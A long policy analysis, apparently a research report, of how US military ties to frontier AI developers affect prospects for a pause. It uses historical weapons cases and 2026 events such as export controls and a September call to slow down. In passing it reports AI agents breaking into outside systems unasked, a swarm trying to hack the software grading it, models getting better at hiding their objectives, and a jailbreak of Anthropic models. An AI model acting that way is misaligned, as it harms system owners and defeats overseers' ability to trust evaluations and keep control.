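Google's experience shows how this can shape a contract. In April 2026 it signed a classified agreement that allows "any lawful government purpose", according to press reports that Fudan University cites. The agreement includes some of the wording that Anthropic wanted, saying that the Pentagon shouldn't use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. But it doesn't give Google the power to enforce that wording or to veto lawful operations.

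All this evidence is about limits on how the military uses a model. But a developer that stops training hasn't refused the military anything, and would probably feel more pressure from commercial customers than from the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's ability to switch suppliers is mainly an obstacle to one company pausing alone, because it depends on a replacement being available. If a law stopped all five frontier developers, the Pentagon could turn to smaller companies or open-weight models, but these are months behind and the law might cover them too.

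### Secrecy and weaker scrutiny

Public support for a pause depends partly on whether people can see what goes wrong with AI. As more military AI work moves to classified networks, outsiders see fewer of its failures. Voters and most members of Congress may then underestimate the danger. In the example, this means they think *p* is smaller than it is.

According to Fudan University's analysis, researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress have trouble getting technical details about models on the most secret networks. Contracts may also prevent companies from explaining whether they changed a model's safety filters or how its answers reached commanders.

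Fudan's analysis gives the example of a school destroyed in Minab, Iran. The Associated Press reported that an explosion there killed at least 165 people on February 28, 2026, and an American official said anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. The analysis doesn't blame AI, because the public evidence can't show whether Maven or a language model was involved. An outdated target list could have caused the strike without any AI. But if a model did contribute, the public might never find out.

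Official testing has also become weaker in at least one respect. In 2025 the Pentagon halved the size of its operational testing office, which checks whether weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. The smaller office won't necessarily do worse work, but it will have more trouble testing models that change every month or so.

Secrecy about military use doesn't hide most of the evidence people cite for a pause, though. Their main worry is that developers will lose control of more capable models, and much of the evidence for that comes from developers' own tests and from civilian use. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its public prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models had become better at hiding their objectives. The Pentagon's contracts didn't prevent Anthropic from publishing this.

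Secrecy would matter far more if the government classified the training of new models as well as their use. Developers might then be unable to publish evidence of dangerous behavior, and employees who spoke about it could go to prison. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal to move the core researchers to a secure site would make such classification more likely, but the publicly known terms of the current agreements do not.

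### Officials and contractors with a stake in continuing

A new program creates jobs, budgets and reputations. The people who run it then advise the president and Congress on whether it should continue, and they will usually find reasons why it should. They can do this honestly, because someone who spends every day on what AI can do for soldiers will see the harms of a pause more clearly than the benefits.

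This group is growing. It includes the CDAO's staff, the managers of the seven priority projects in the January strategy, and companies such as Palantir that build software around the models. It would grow much faster if Congress approved the $55 billion for autonomous systems. Spending on that scale usually reaches factories in many congressional districts, so legislators have their own reason to protect it. The rules may not keep up. According to Fudan University's analysis, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the policy on military AI is "where we probably lag behind".

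In the example, these officials matter because they estimate the costs. Suppose the true military cost is 30, but the Pentagon tells the president it is 80. The total then rises from 50 to 100, and the threshold from 5 percent to 10. The president can't easily check the estimate, because it rests on classified information and most of the people who understand it best work on the program.

But companies and officials can benefit from using AI without needing anyone to train more capable models. Palantir could profit for years from connecting existing models to military data, and a pause might even help it by making those models easier to test and support. The managers of a drone program might prefer a stable model to one that changes every month. The officials most likely to object to a pause are those whose projects need better models than currently exist, and there is no public count of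 those projects.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat

The Manhattan Project is an example of a defense program that continued after its original reason, the fear of a German bomb, had disappeared. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder to speed up the project than in the months after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

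Joseph Rotblat, the scientist who left, described in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* why his colleagues stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed the project should have stopped, but feared saying so would damage their careers. Secrecy also helped limit dissent. Rotblat had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't start an argument among them.

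The money already spent on the atomic bomb added to the pressure to finish it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the head of war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt in a memo that spending was approaching $2 billion and that a failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. He suggested an independent review, noting that even eminent scientists may continue a project rather than admit failure. A review could have led the government to cut back, but his warning gave officials a strong reason to want a working bomb.

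Officials had reasons beyond habit and self-interest to continue the project after Germany collapsed. The United States was still fighting Japan, and many officials expected an invasion to kill huge numbers of people. Some also saw Russia as a rival. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over he had come to regard Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

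The careers, the curiosity and the sunk costs have close parallels in AI. If China fell behind or agreed to stop, people could likewise find a new justification for an AI program that had been justified by fear of China. But China is still competing, so nobody knows yet whether American AI development would continue without a serious rival. It probably would, because unlike the bomb, AI earns its makers billions of dollars a month. Unlike Rotblat, AI researchers can argue in public about whether to stop.

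The government also controlled the Manhattan Project more directly than it controls AI developers. Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the project with an order, but if President Trump canceled every Pentagon AI contract, the developers would still train their next models.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–50

In the second case, a president chose to develop a new weapon against expert advice. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than many Americans expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

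The advisers, led by Oppenheimer, reported on October 30, 1949. They thought a determined effort would probably produce the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed making one. Six thought the United States should never build it, because it could destroy cities on such a scale that it might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test if someone cheated, and that America had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

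The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, answered that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States didn't. Truman agreed, and on January 31, 1950, he announced that work on it would continue, saying he had to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor. He did not first propose the pledge to the Soviet Union.

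The parallel with AI is fairly close. Experts who understood the technology warned against it, the government couldn't be sure what its rival was doing, and the military objected mainly to losing relative advantage. The existing atomic bombs would have kept working, just as current AI models would during a pause. Secrecy also narrowed the debate, since few people knew about the debate before the announcement and the advisers' report stayed secret for more than two decades.

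AI differs from the hydrogen bomb in ways that make a pause both harder and easier. The hydrogen bomb had no civilian use, so giving it up would have cost the economy very little, while a pause in AI would cost companies and their customers a great deal. Instruments could detect a hydrogen bomb test from far away, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data center. On the other hand, if developers could lose control of advanced AI, the country that builds it is also in danger. That gives both sides a reason to stop that neither had in 1950, since a hydrogen bomb wouldn't go off by itself.

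Truman's defenders can point out that the Soviet Union tested a bomb with hydrogen fuel nine months after the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This evidence counts against the idea that stopping alone would have worked. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi's pledge, which would have relied on detecting tests rather than on trust.

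### How much is due to the contracts, and how much to China

The hydrogen bomb decision also suggests that fear of a rival can be enough to defeat a pause. In 1950 the armed forces had no hydrogen bombs to depend on, and no company was making money selling them. Some scientists and officials wanted the program, but the argument that persuaded Truman was about the Soviet Union.

Much the same seems to be true of AI. President Biden made leadership in AI a security goal in October 2024, eight months before the CDAO signed its first prototype agreement. So the policy can't have come from those agreements, and the Pentagon probably signed them partly because of the policy. If the Pentagon canceled them all, officials would still worry about China and still think the country might need the developers' next models.

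In the invented example, suppose that 25 of the 30 points of military harm from a pause come from rivalry with China and would exist even if the Pentagon had never bought a frontier model. The other 5 come from the defense ties, such as drones waiting for better software and plans that staff would have to redo. The ties would then raise the threshold from 4.5 to 5 percent. These numbers could be quite wrong, but rivalry seems to matter more than the ties, because existing models would keep running and the Pentagon has shown it can change its plans.

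The contracts could still matter more than this if they make the rivalry with China look worse than it is. The Pentagon and the developers exchange threat briefings and risk forecasts, and they could make each other more worried about China without either having better evidence. The briefings are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

The effect of the ties would be easiest to see if China agreed to a pause that inspectors could check. Most of the 25 points would disappear, but the drone programs, the monthly speed reports and the officials responsible for them would remain. The threshold would be about 2.5 percent instead of 2 percent, so the ties would change the government's decision only if its estimate fell between the two. They could change it more often if the same officials also had to advise the president on whether to trust the inspections.

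## How defense ties could make a pause easier

Defense ties could also help bring about a pause, because only the government could make every American developer stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes part of this case. He argues that only a government can put superintelligence under a proper chain of command, but he wants the United States to build a lead before it slows down.

Defense ties could give officials better information about the dangers of AI models. Developers understand their own models well, but they can't test them against the defenses of military networks or compare them with intelligence on foreign hackers. The NSA can do both, and a president is more likely to believe its warnings than those of a company or a campaigner. In the invented example of a government weighing a pause, defense ties raised the threshold for pausing from a 4.5-point to a 5-point reduction in the chance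 of disaster. Suppose officials at first think a pause would lower that chance by 3 points, and then classified tests convince them that the true figure is 6. The government would pause despite the higher threshold. The tests could also make a pause less likely, by giving officials good reason to think it is less needed.

The government can also help protect AI models from theft. A pause is less useful if a rival can steal the best American model and keep improving it, and few companies can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service on their own. In his June 2026 memorandum, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Better security would help the United States race, but it would also make an American lead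 last longer during a pause.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the security agencies a larger role in testing models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

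An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump pulled a version of the order after companies complained of overregulation. He worried that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Participation in the reviews is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Emil Michael nonetheless thought OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic" had agreed to the reviews. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short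 to find problems.

For a pause, the tests have two more weaknesses. They measure hacking ability, so they could miss a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as a tendency to deceive the people overseeing it. They also come late, since a model that is a month from release has finished most of its training. An assessment during development would give officials an earlier warning, but developers can choose whether to request one.

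### The undisclosed measures of August

By early August, OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. On August 4, White House officials met more than ten companies to go over the finished framework for reviewing models. The officials showed the details only to those companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The framework exempts open-weight models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported.

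The White House still hadn't published the AI review framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies have promised to do anything if a model fails a test. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the secrecy also favors large companies because they have read the rules and smaller competitors mostly haven't.

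Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who thinks a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved each one individually. The administration opposes AI regulation, and Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing only weeks earlier. This is good evidence that the government can hold back a release without a new law, but weaker evidence that it can stop training, which OpenAI was free to continue.

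### Export controls and Emil Michael's warning

The government used a harsher measure against Anthropic in June, when export controls took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The Commerce Department required a license to provide either model to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company saw no way to comply without cutting off access for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

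People disagree about why the government imposed the export controls. Rasser reports that Amazon's security researchers had apparently found a way around the models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, mentions other explanations, including the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

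In October Michael presented the episode as a precedent. By then he was a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force, where he was responsible for the government's relations with developers. In an interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he said the government could use export controls and other executive powers on companies that don't cooperate. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also mentioned Justice Department enforcement.

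Michael was talking about cooperation in general, and nothing in the published accounts suggests he had a pause in mind. He even questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous before a rival does it, which is close to what supporters of a coordinated pause want. An official could also use the same threat against a developer that slowed down when the government wanted it to speed up.

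Export controls mainly restrict who can use a model, but they could also slow training by keeping some of a company's researchers from working on it. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, and Froman notes that some of them built and maintain the models that the June order covered. If the Commerce Department required licenses for such people to work on larger models and granted none, developers would immediately lose part of their research staff. They could continue with citizens and permanent residents, though, and some of the excluded researchers might join foreign rivals.

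The order's legal basis is uncertain. Rasser cites an argument from the Harvard Law Review that a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server hasn't received the software, because the software never leaves the country. The argument is weaker for researchers who handle the code itself. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the order on June 23.

### Other ways to make developers slow down

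The government's mildest option is to set purchasing rules. The Pentagon could require safety tests before it buys a model, or refuse to buy any model that a company trained in breach of a pause. These rules would affect only sales to the Pentagon, which bring developers so little revenue that they could easily do without them. The effect would be larger if banks and hospitals adopted the same rules.

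Excluding a supplier, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, also restricts sales. Exclusion would slow training only if it cut a company off from the computers it uses for training. Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic might have done that, but it had no legal basis.

Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things, so it's an awkward tool for making them stop. Under some conditions, the act lets the president decide who gets scarce materials. A president could try to use that power to reserve AI chips for military work, leaving fewer for training. A direct order to stop training would be harder to defend in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

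Two lesser-known parts of the act would probably help more. One lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, to make developers report their largest training runs. The other, section 708, lets competitors make agreements under government supervision and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it during the COVID-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. Developers might also be able to use it to slow down together, which would address one of the main legal obstacles to a private agreement. But the government would first have to find a threat to national defense, and officials who believe a slowdown would itself threaten national defense wouldn't make that finding.

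If the government moved AI research into a classified program, the work could slow because officials would decide who could join and many researchers couldn't get a clearance. But the executive branch can generally classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produces for it, so it couldn't just declare a private company's research secret. Nuclear weapons design is an exception because Congress passed a special law for it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the research had stopped.

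None of these powers clearly lets a president order a company to stop training, but a developer facing export controls and a Justice Department investigation might well agree to a request it had every right to refuse. A pause that depended on such pressure would be fragile, because the next official could drop it without explanation. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security risks of frontier models, with emergency powers and protection against capture by the industry. If Congress extended such an agency's powers to training, a pause would be much more secure.

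### Would one central project be easier to stop?

A single national project would be easier to pause than several private ones. Today a domestic pause has to cover at least five companies, each afraid that another will cheat. If the government ran one project and banned the rest, the president could halt it with an order. The project would have no investors to satisfy and no domestic rival to beat. China would know whose promise it was relying on, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit.

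But Katzke and Futerman worry about a few people in one government holding a power that nobody else can check. The president could restart a central project as easily as stop it, and Congress and the courts would depend on the people running it for information.

Several competing companies also provide checks that a single project would lack. Amazon's researchers, for example, apparently found the jailbreak in Anthropic's models. In a secret central project, the only people able to find such a flaw might be those whose careers depended on the project's success. Researchers who disagreed with their managers would also have no rival to join.

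The Manhattan Project shows that central control doesn't guarantee a halt, since its one owner could have stopped it and didn't. Centralizing AI development would make a halt easier to carry out once the president wanted one, but it would probably make it harder for anyone else to persuade the president. Centralization alone also wouldn't stop foreign developers.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

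Governments have sometimes limited weapons they controlled. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. Governments carried out all the tests, so leaders could end them by order. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped.

The two sides had no treaty and no inspectors. That summer, their experts had agreed that a worldwide network of 160 to 170 land stations and some ships could detect most explosions. New American data then showed that small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. American scientists also continued tiny nuclear experiments that their government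 didn't count as tests.

At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on September 1. It had evidently prepared for months, because a long series of tests followed, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. The United States began underground tests within about two weeks but didn't resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

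The moratorium still stopped the three powers' tests for almost three years, longer than most proposed AI pauses would last. But the side that secretly prepared to break it gained an advantage. Developers could also prepare in secret during an AI pause by continuing their experiments and stockpiling chips, so inspectors would have to look for preparations as well as training runs.

### The test ban of 1963

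The next agreement lasted because it covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because checking for those would have required the Soviet Union to let inspectors in.

Kennedy also won the qualified support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an active program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. With their support, the treaty passed the Senate by 80 votes to 19. This is one of the better historical arguments that defense ties could help. Senators who would have ignored a peace campaigner listened to generals, and a Pentagon that knew frontier AI well could likewise reassure Congress that a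 pause was safe.

The military supported the treaty on the condition that nuclear testing could continue. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before. If the Pentagon helped to design an AI pause, it might similarly insist on exceptions for the most important military research.

### The end of the American biological weapons program

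President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is the case that best fits the argument for state control. He renounced them without waiting for the Soviet Union and had the Pentagon plan the destruction of its stocks. The military owned the weapons and ran the program, so Nixon didn't need Congress to pass a law, and he didn't need to persuade any company's shareholders.

Biological weapons were also easy to give up. They acted slowly, depended on the weather, and could spread to friendly troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. That concern might apply to AI. If other countries can copy each new American model within months, building more capable models also helps rivals and criminals.

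In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built a huge program. State control, which had let Nixon end the American program quickly, also let Soviet leaders hide theirs.

### Verification, military value and a willing leader

In these cases, agreements lasted when each side could check on the other, and leaders gave up the most when the weapon had little military use. The United States also had a president who wanted to stop. Defense ties affect each of these conditions differently for AI.

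Defense ties would probably make it easier to verify a pause in the United States. Officials who know how the developers train models would have a better idea of what to inspect, and the NSA could help protect the inspectors' data. Verifying a pause in China would be harder. The largest training runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a treaty could start with those runs, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. Smaller experiments, like underground tests, would be hard to detect, and developers could use them to keep making progress.

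Of the conditions that helped the United States give up biological weapons in 1969, low military value is the one AI meets least well. The Pentagon wants newer models within 30 days, and there was no similar demand for biological weapons. But officials who use the models every day might learn that existing ones are good enough for most jobs. They might also decide that a model they can't control is a poor weapon.

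The president's willingness may matter most, since he could use several of these powers without waiting for Congress. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump weakened his own executive order because he thought it might slow the country down, and that his vice president has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no legal authority of its own and that its first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

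The task force could still change some minds. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Michael is also building a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force has until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. If the warnings are serious enough, they will reach officials who have already shown they can take a model offline within days.

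## The September 2026 call for a slowdown

In September 2026, leading figures at four of the five main frontier developers said publicly that AI development should slow down, and President Trump refused. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether defense ties hinder a pause. Three of the four companies were supplying the Pentagon at the time, and the fourth, Anthropic, was fighting its exclusion in court. The test is imperfect because the executives wanted a slowdown rather than a pause, and Trump had no bill or treaty to sign or reject.

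### The months before the call

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code going into its codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic still argued against pausing alone, because it thought doing so would change who led the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needed.

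In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The signers, who were not yet asking for a slowdown, included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk going first.

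By early September, some of the signers wanted to start slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Around September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the threat AI poses to humanity.

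On September 10, Trump dismissed fears of extinction and talked about America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). So when the executives spoke two days later, they were asking him to change his mind.

### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on the morning of September 12, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the software grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

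Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly. He did not want a pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

Anthropic immediately committed to only one part of the plan, "embedded evaluators". These are outside experts with offices, badges and laptops at the company, who can check its training methods as well as its finished models. They make Anthropic easier to inspect but don't slow its work. They could help a slowdown because rivals could later use the same evaluators to verify one another's promises.

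Amodei included limits on speed in his call for coordination among companies in democratic countries. He said this coordination would need government support because some forms of it are legally difficult. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted an antitrust waiver.

The last part of the plan was coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

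Amodei also set a limit on how far the democracies should slow down by themselves. If they slowed by more than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". The lead limits the total delay, however gradual the slowdown. If American developers were six months ahead and halved their pace, they would make six months of progress in a year while Chinese developers made twelve. That six-month delay would use up the whole lead, and a gentler slowdown would only take longer to do so.

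The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is only six to seven months in cyber capabilities. It may be longer in other fields, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from. Still, if the lead is close to six months, the democracies can't gain the year or two Amodei mentions unless China joins in or export controls on chips hold it back. He supports trying both.

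### What the other executives endorsed

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the other endorsements came within nine hours. They were much shorter than the essay. At about 11 a.m., Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." He attached no conditions and didn't promise that xAI would do anything.

OpenAI's Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. with "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Altman went further than Musk by saying OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

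Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay pointed toward "the right path forward" but that "the details need working through". Hassabis is also chief scientist of Google's parent, Alphabet, but he doesn't run the company, so he couldn't decide on his own to slow Google's AI work. Nobody from Meta appears in Berkowitz's account of the day.

The executives agreed that AI development should slow down, and two of them agreed to let inspectors in. None named a speed, a date or a maximum size for training runs. Berkowitz pointed out that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

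### How the government answered

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, replied late that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect big companies from smaller competitors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also told the companies they could simply stop.

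Both men were right that no law requires a company to train a better model, but companies that slow down together still face an antitrust problem. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint was built from the executives' public statements. A court may well throw the case out, since agreeing with a rival's essay is very different from signing a pact. But company lawyers will have noticed that public statements alone led to a lawsuit within about a week.

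Asked at a golf tournament in Ireland on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

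Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more open to safety rules. He wanted "some guardrails" and one big meeting with the industry's leaders. But he also said losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat". Johnson's answer is a clearer example of the security framing than Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which could be about money as much as war.

The Pentagon's AI chief used the phrase "unilateral disarmament". A former official had said the same about the NSA giving up Anthropic's Mythos model. The phrase fits an American slowdown that continues after China has caught up, but not one that China has also accepted. It is a poor description of Amodei's plan, because he wanted the democracies to stop slowing down before they lost their lead.

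On September 19 Trump announced that he was forming an "AI Force" and wouldn't allow AI development to slow. He called the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*. He also promised some vigilance, saying of AI that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows" and that the government would be "looking for BAD", in a post quoted in Graham's *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry* (2026).

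### The hotline, the accord and the task force

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the United States later in September, which gave Trump a chance to propose a joint slowdown. The two governments instead agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) praised the hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. The hotline doesn't limit anyone's research, but limits could be easier to discuss after the two governments have spent a year telling each other about accidents. The agreement also shows that an administration determined to win a race can make at least a small safety arrangement with its rival.

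On September 29, Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed, as did Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's finding that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was a security risk.

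According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of checks on frontier models: controls during training and use, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. It also calls on companies to make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. None of these terms limits how fast a company improves its models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

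Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That is a fair description, but the accord gave Amodei part of what he wanted. Every frontier developer had accepted outside auditors in principle, though not necessarily with the employee-like access he had proposed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature makes those meetings look less like an antitrust conspiracy, but the accord isn't an antitrust exemption, and a judge wouldn't have to treat it as one. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

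In early October, Trump announced the AI Force under a new name, the Super Intelligence Force. He had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) describes it as a task force for coordinating the administration's policy, though its name sounds like a new branch of the armed forces. Trump said its purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026).

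The September call indirectly gave a senior defense official a larger part in AI policy, because the Pentagon's Emil Michael became a vice chair of the task force Trump set up. Once developers report their incidents to him, Michael may see more evidence of danger than almost anyone else in government, but Trump didn't create the task force to slow AI development.

### Did any developer slow down?

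There is little public sign of a slowdown. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to let AI work more independently, including a personal assistant. During the event, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had put off its share sale but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

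Developers also kept releasing new models. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, counted Google DeepMind's release of November 18 as the company's fourth in seven weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the same month. These releases may not show whether the companies had slowed down, because they had probably done much of the training before September 12. A developer that began to slow down that day might not have released fewer models until 2027.

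The pace of research is a better measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which the independent evaluator had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Amodei had warned about this process, and it was still under way at his own company a month after his essay. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have moved even faster without the essay.

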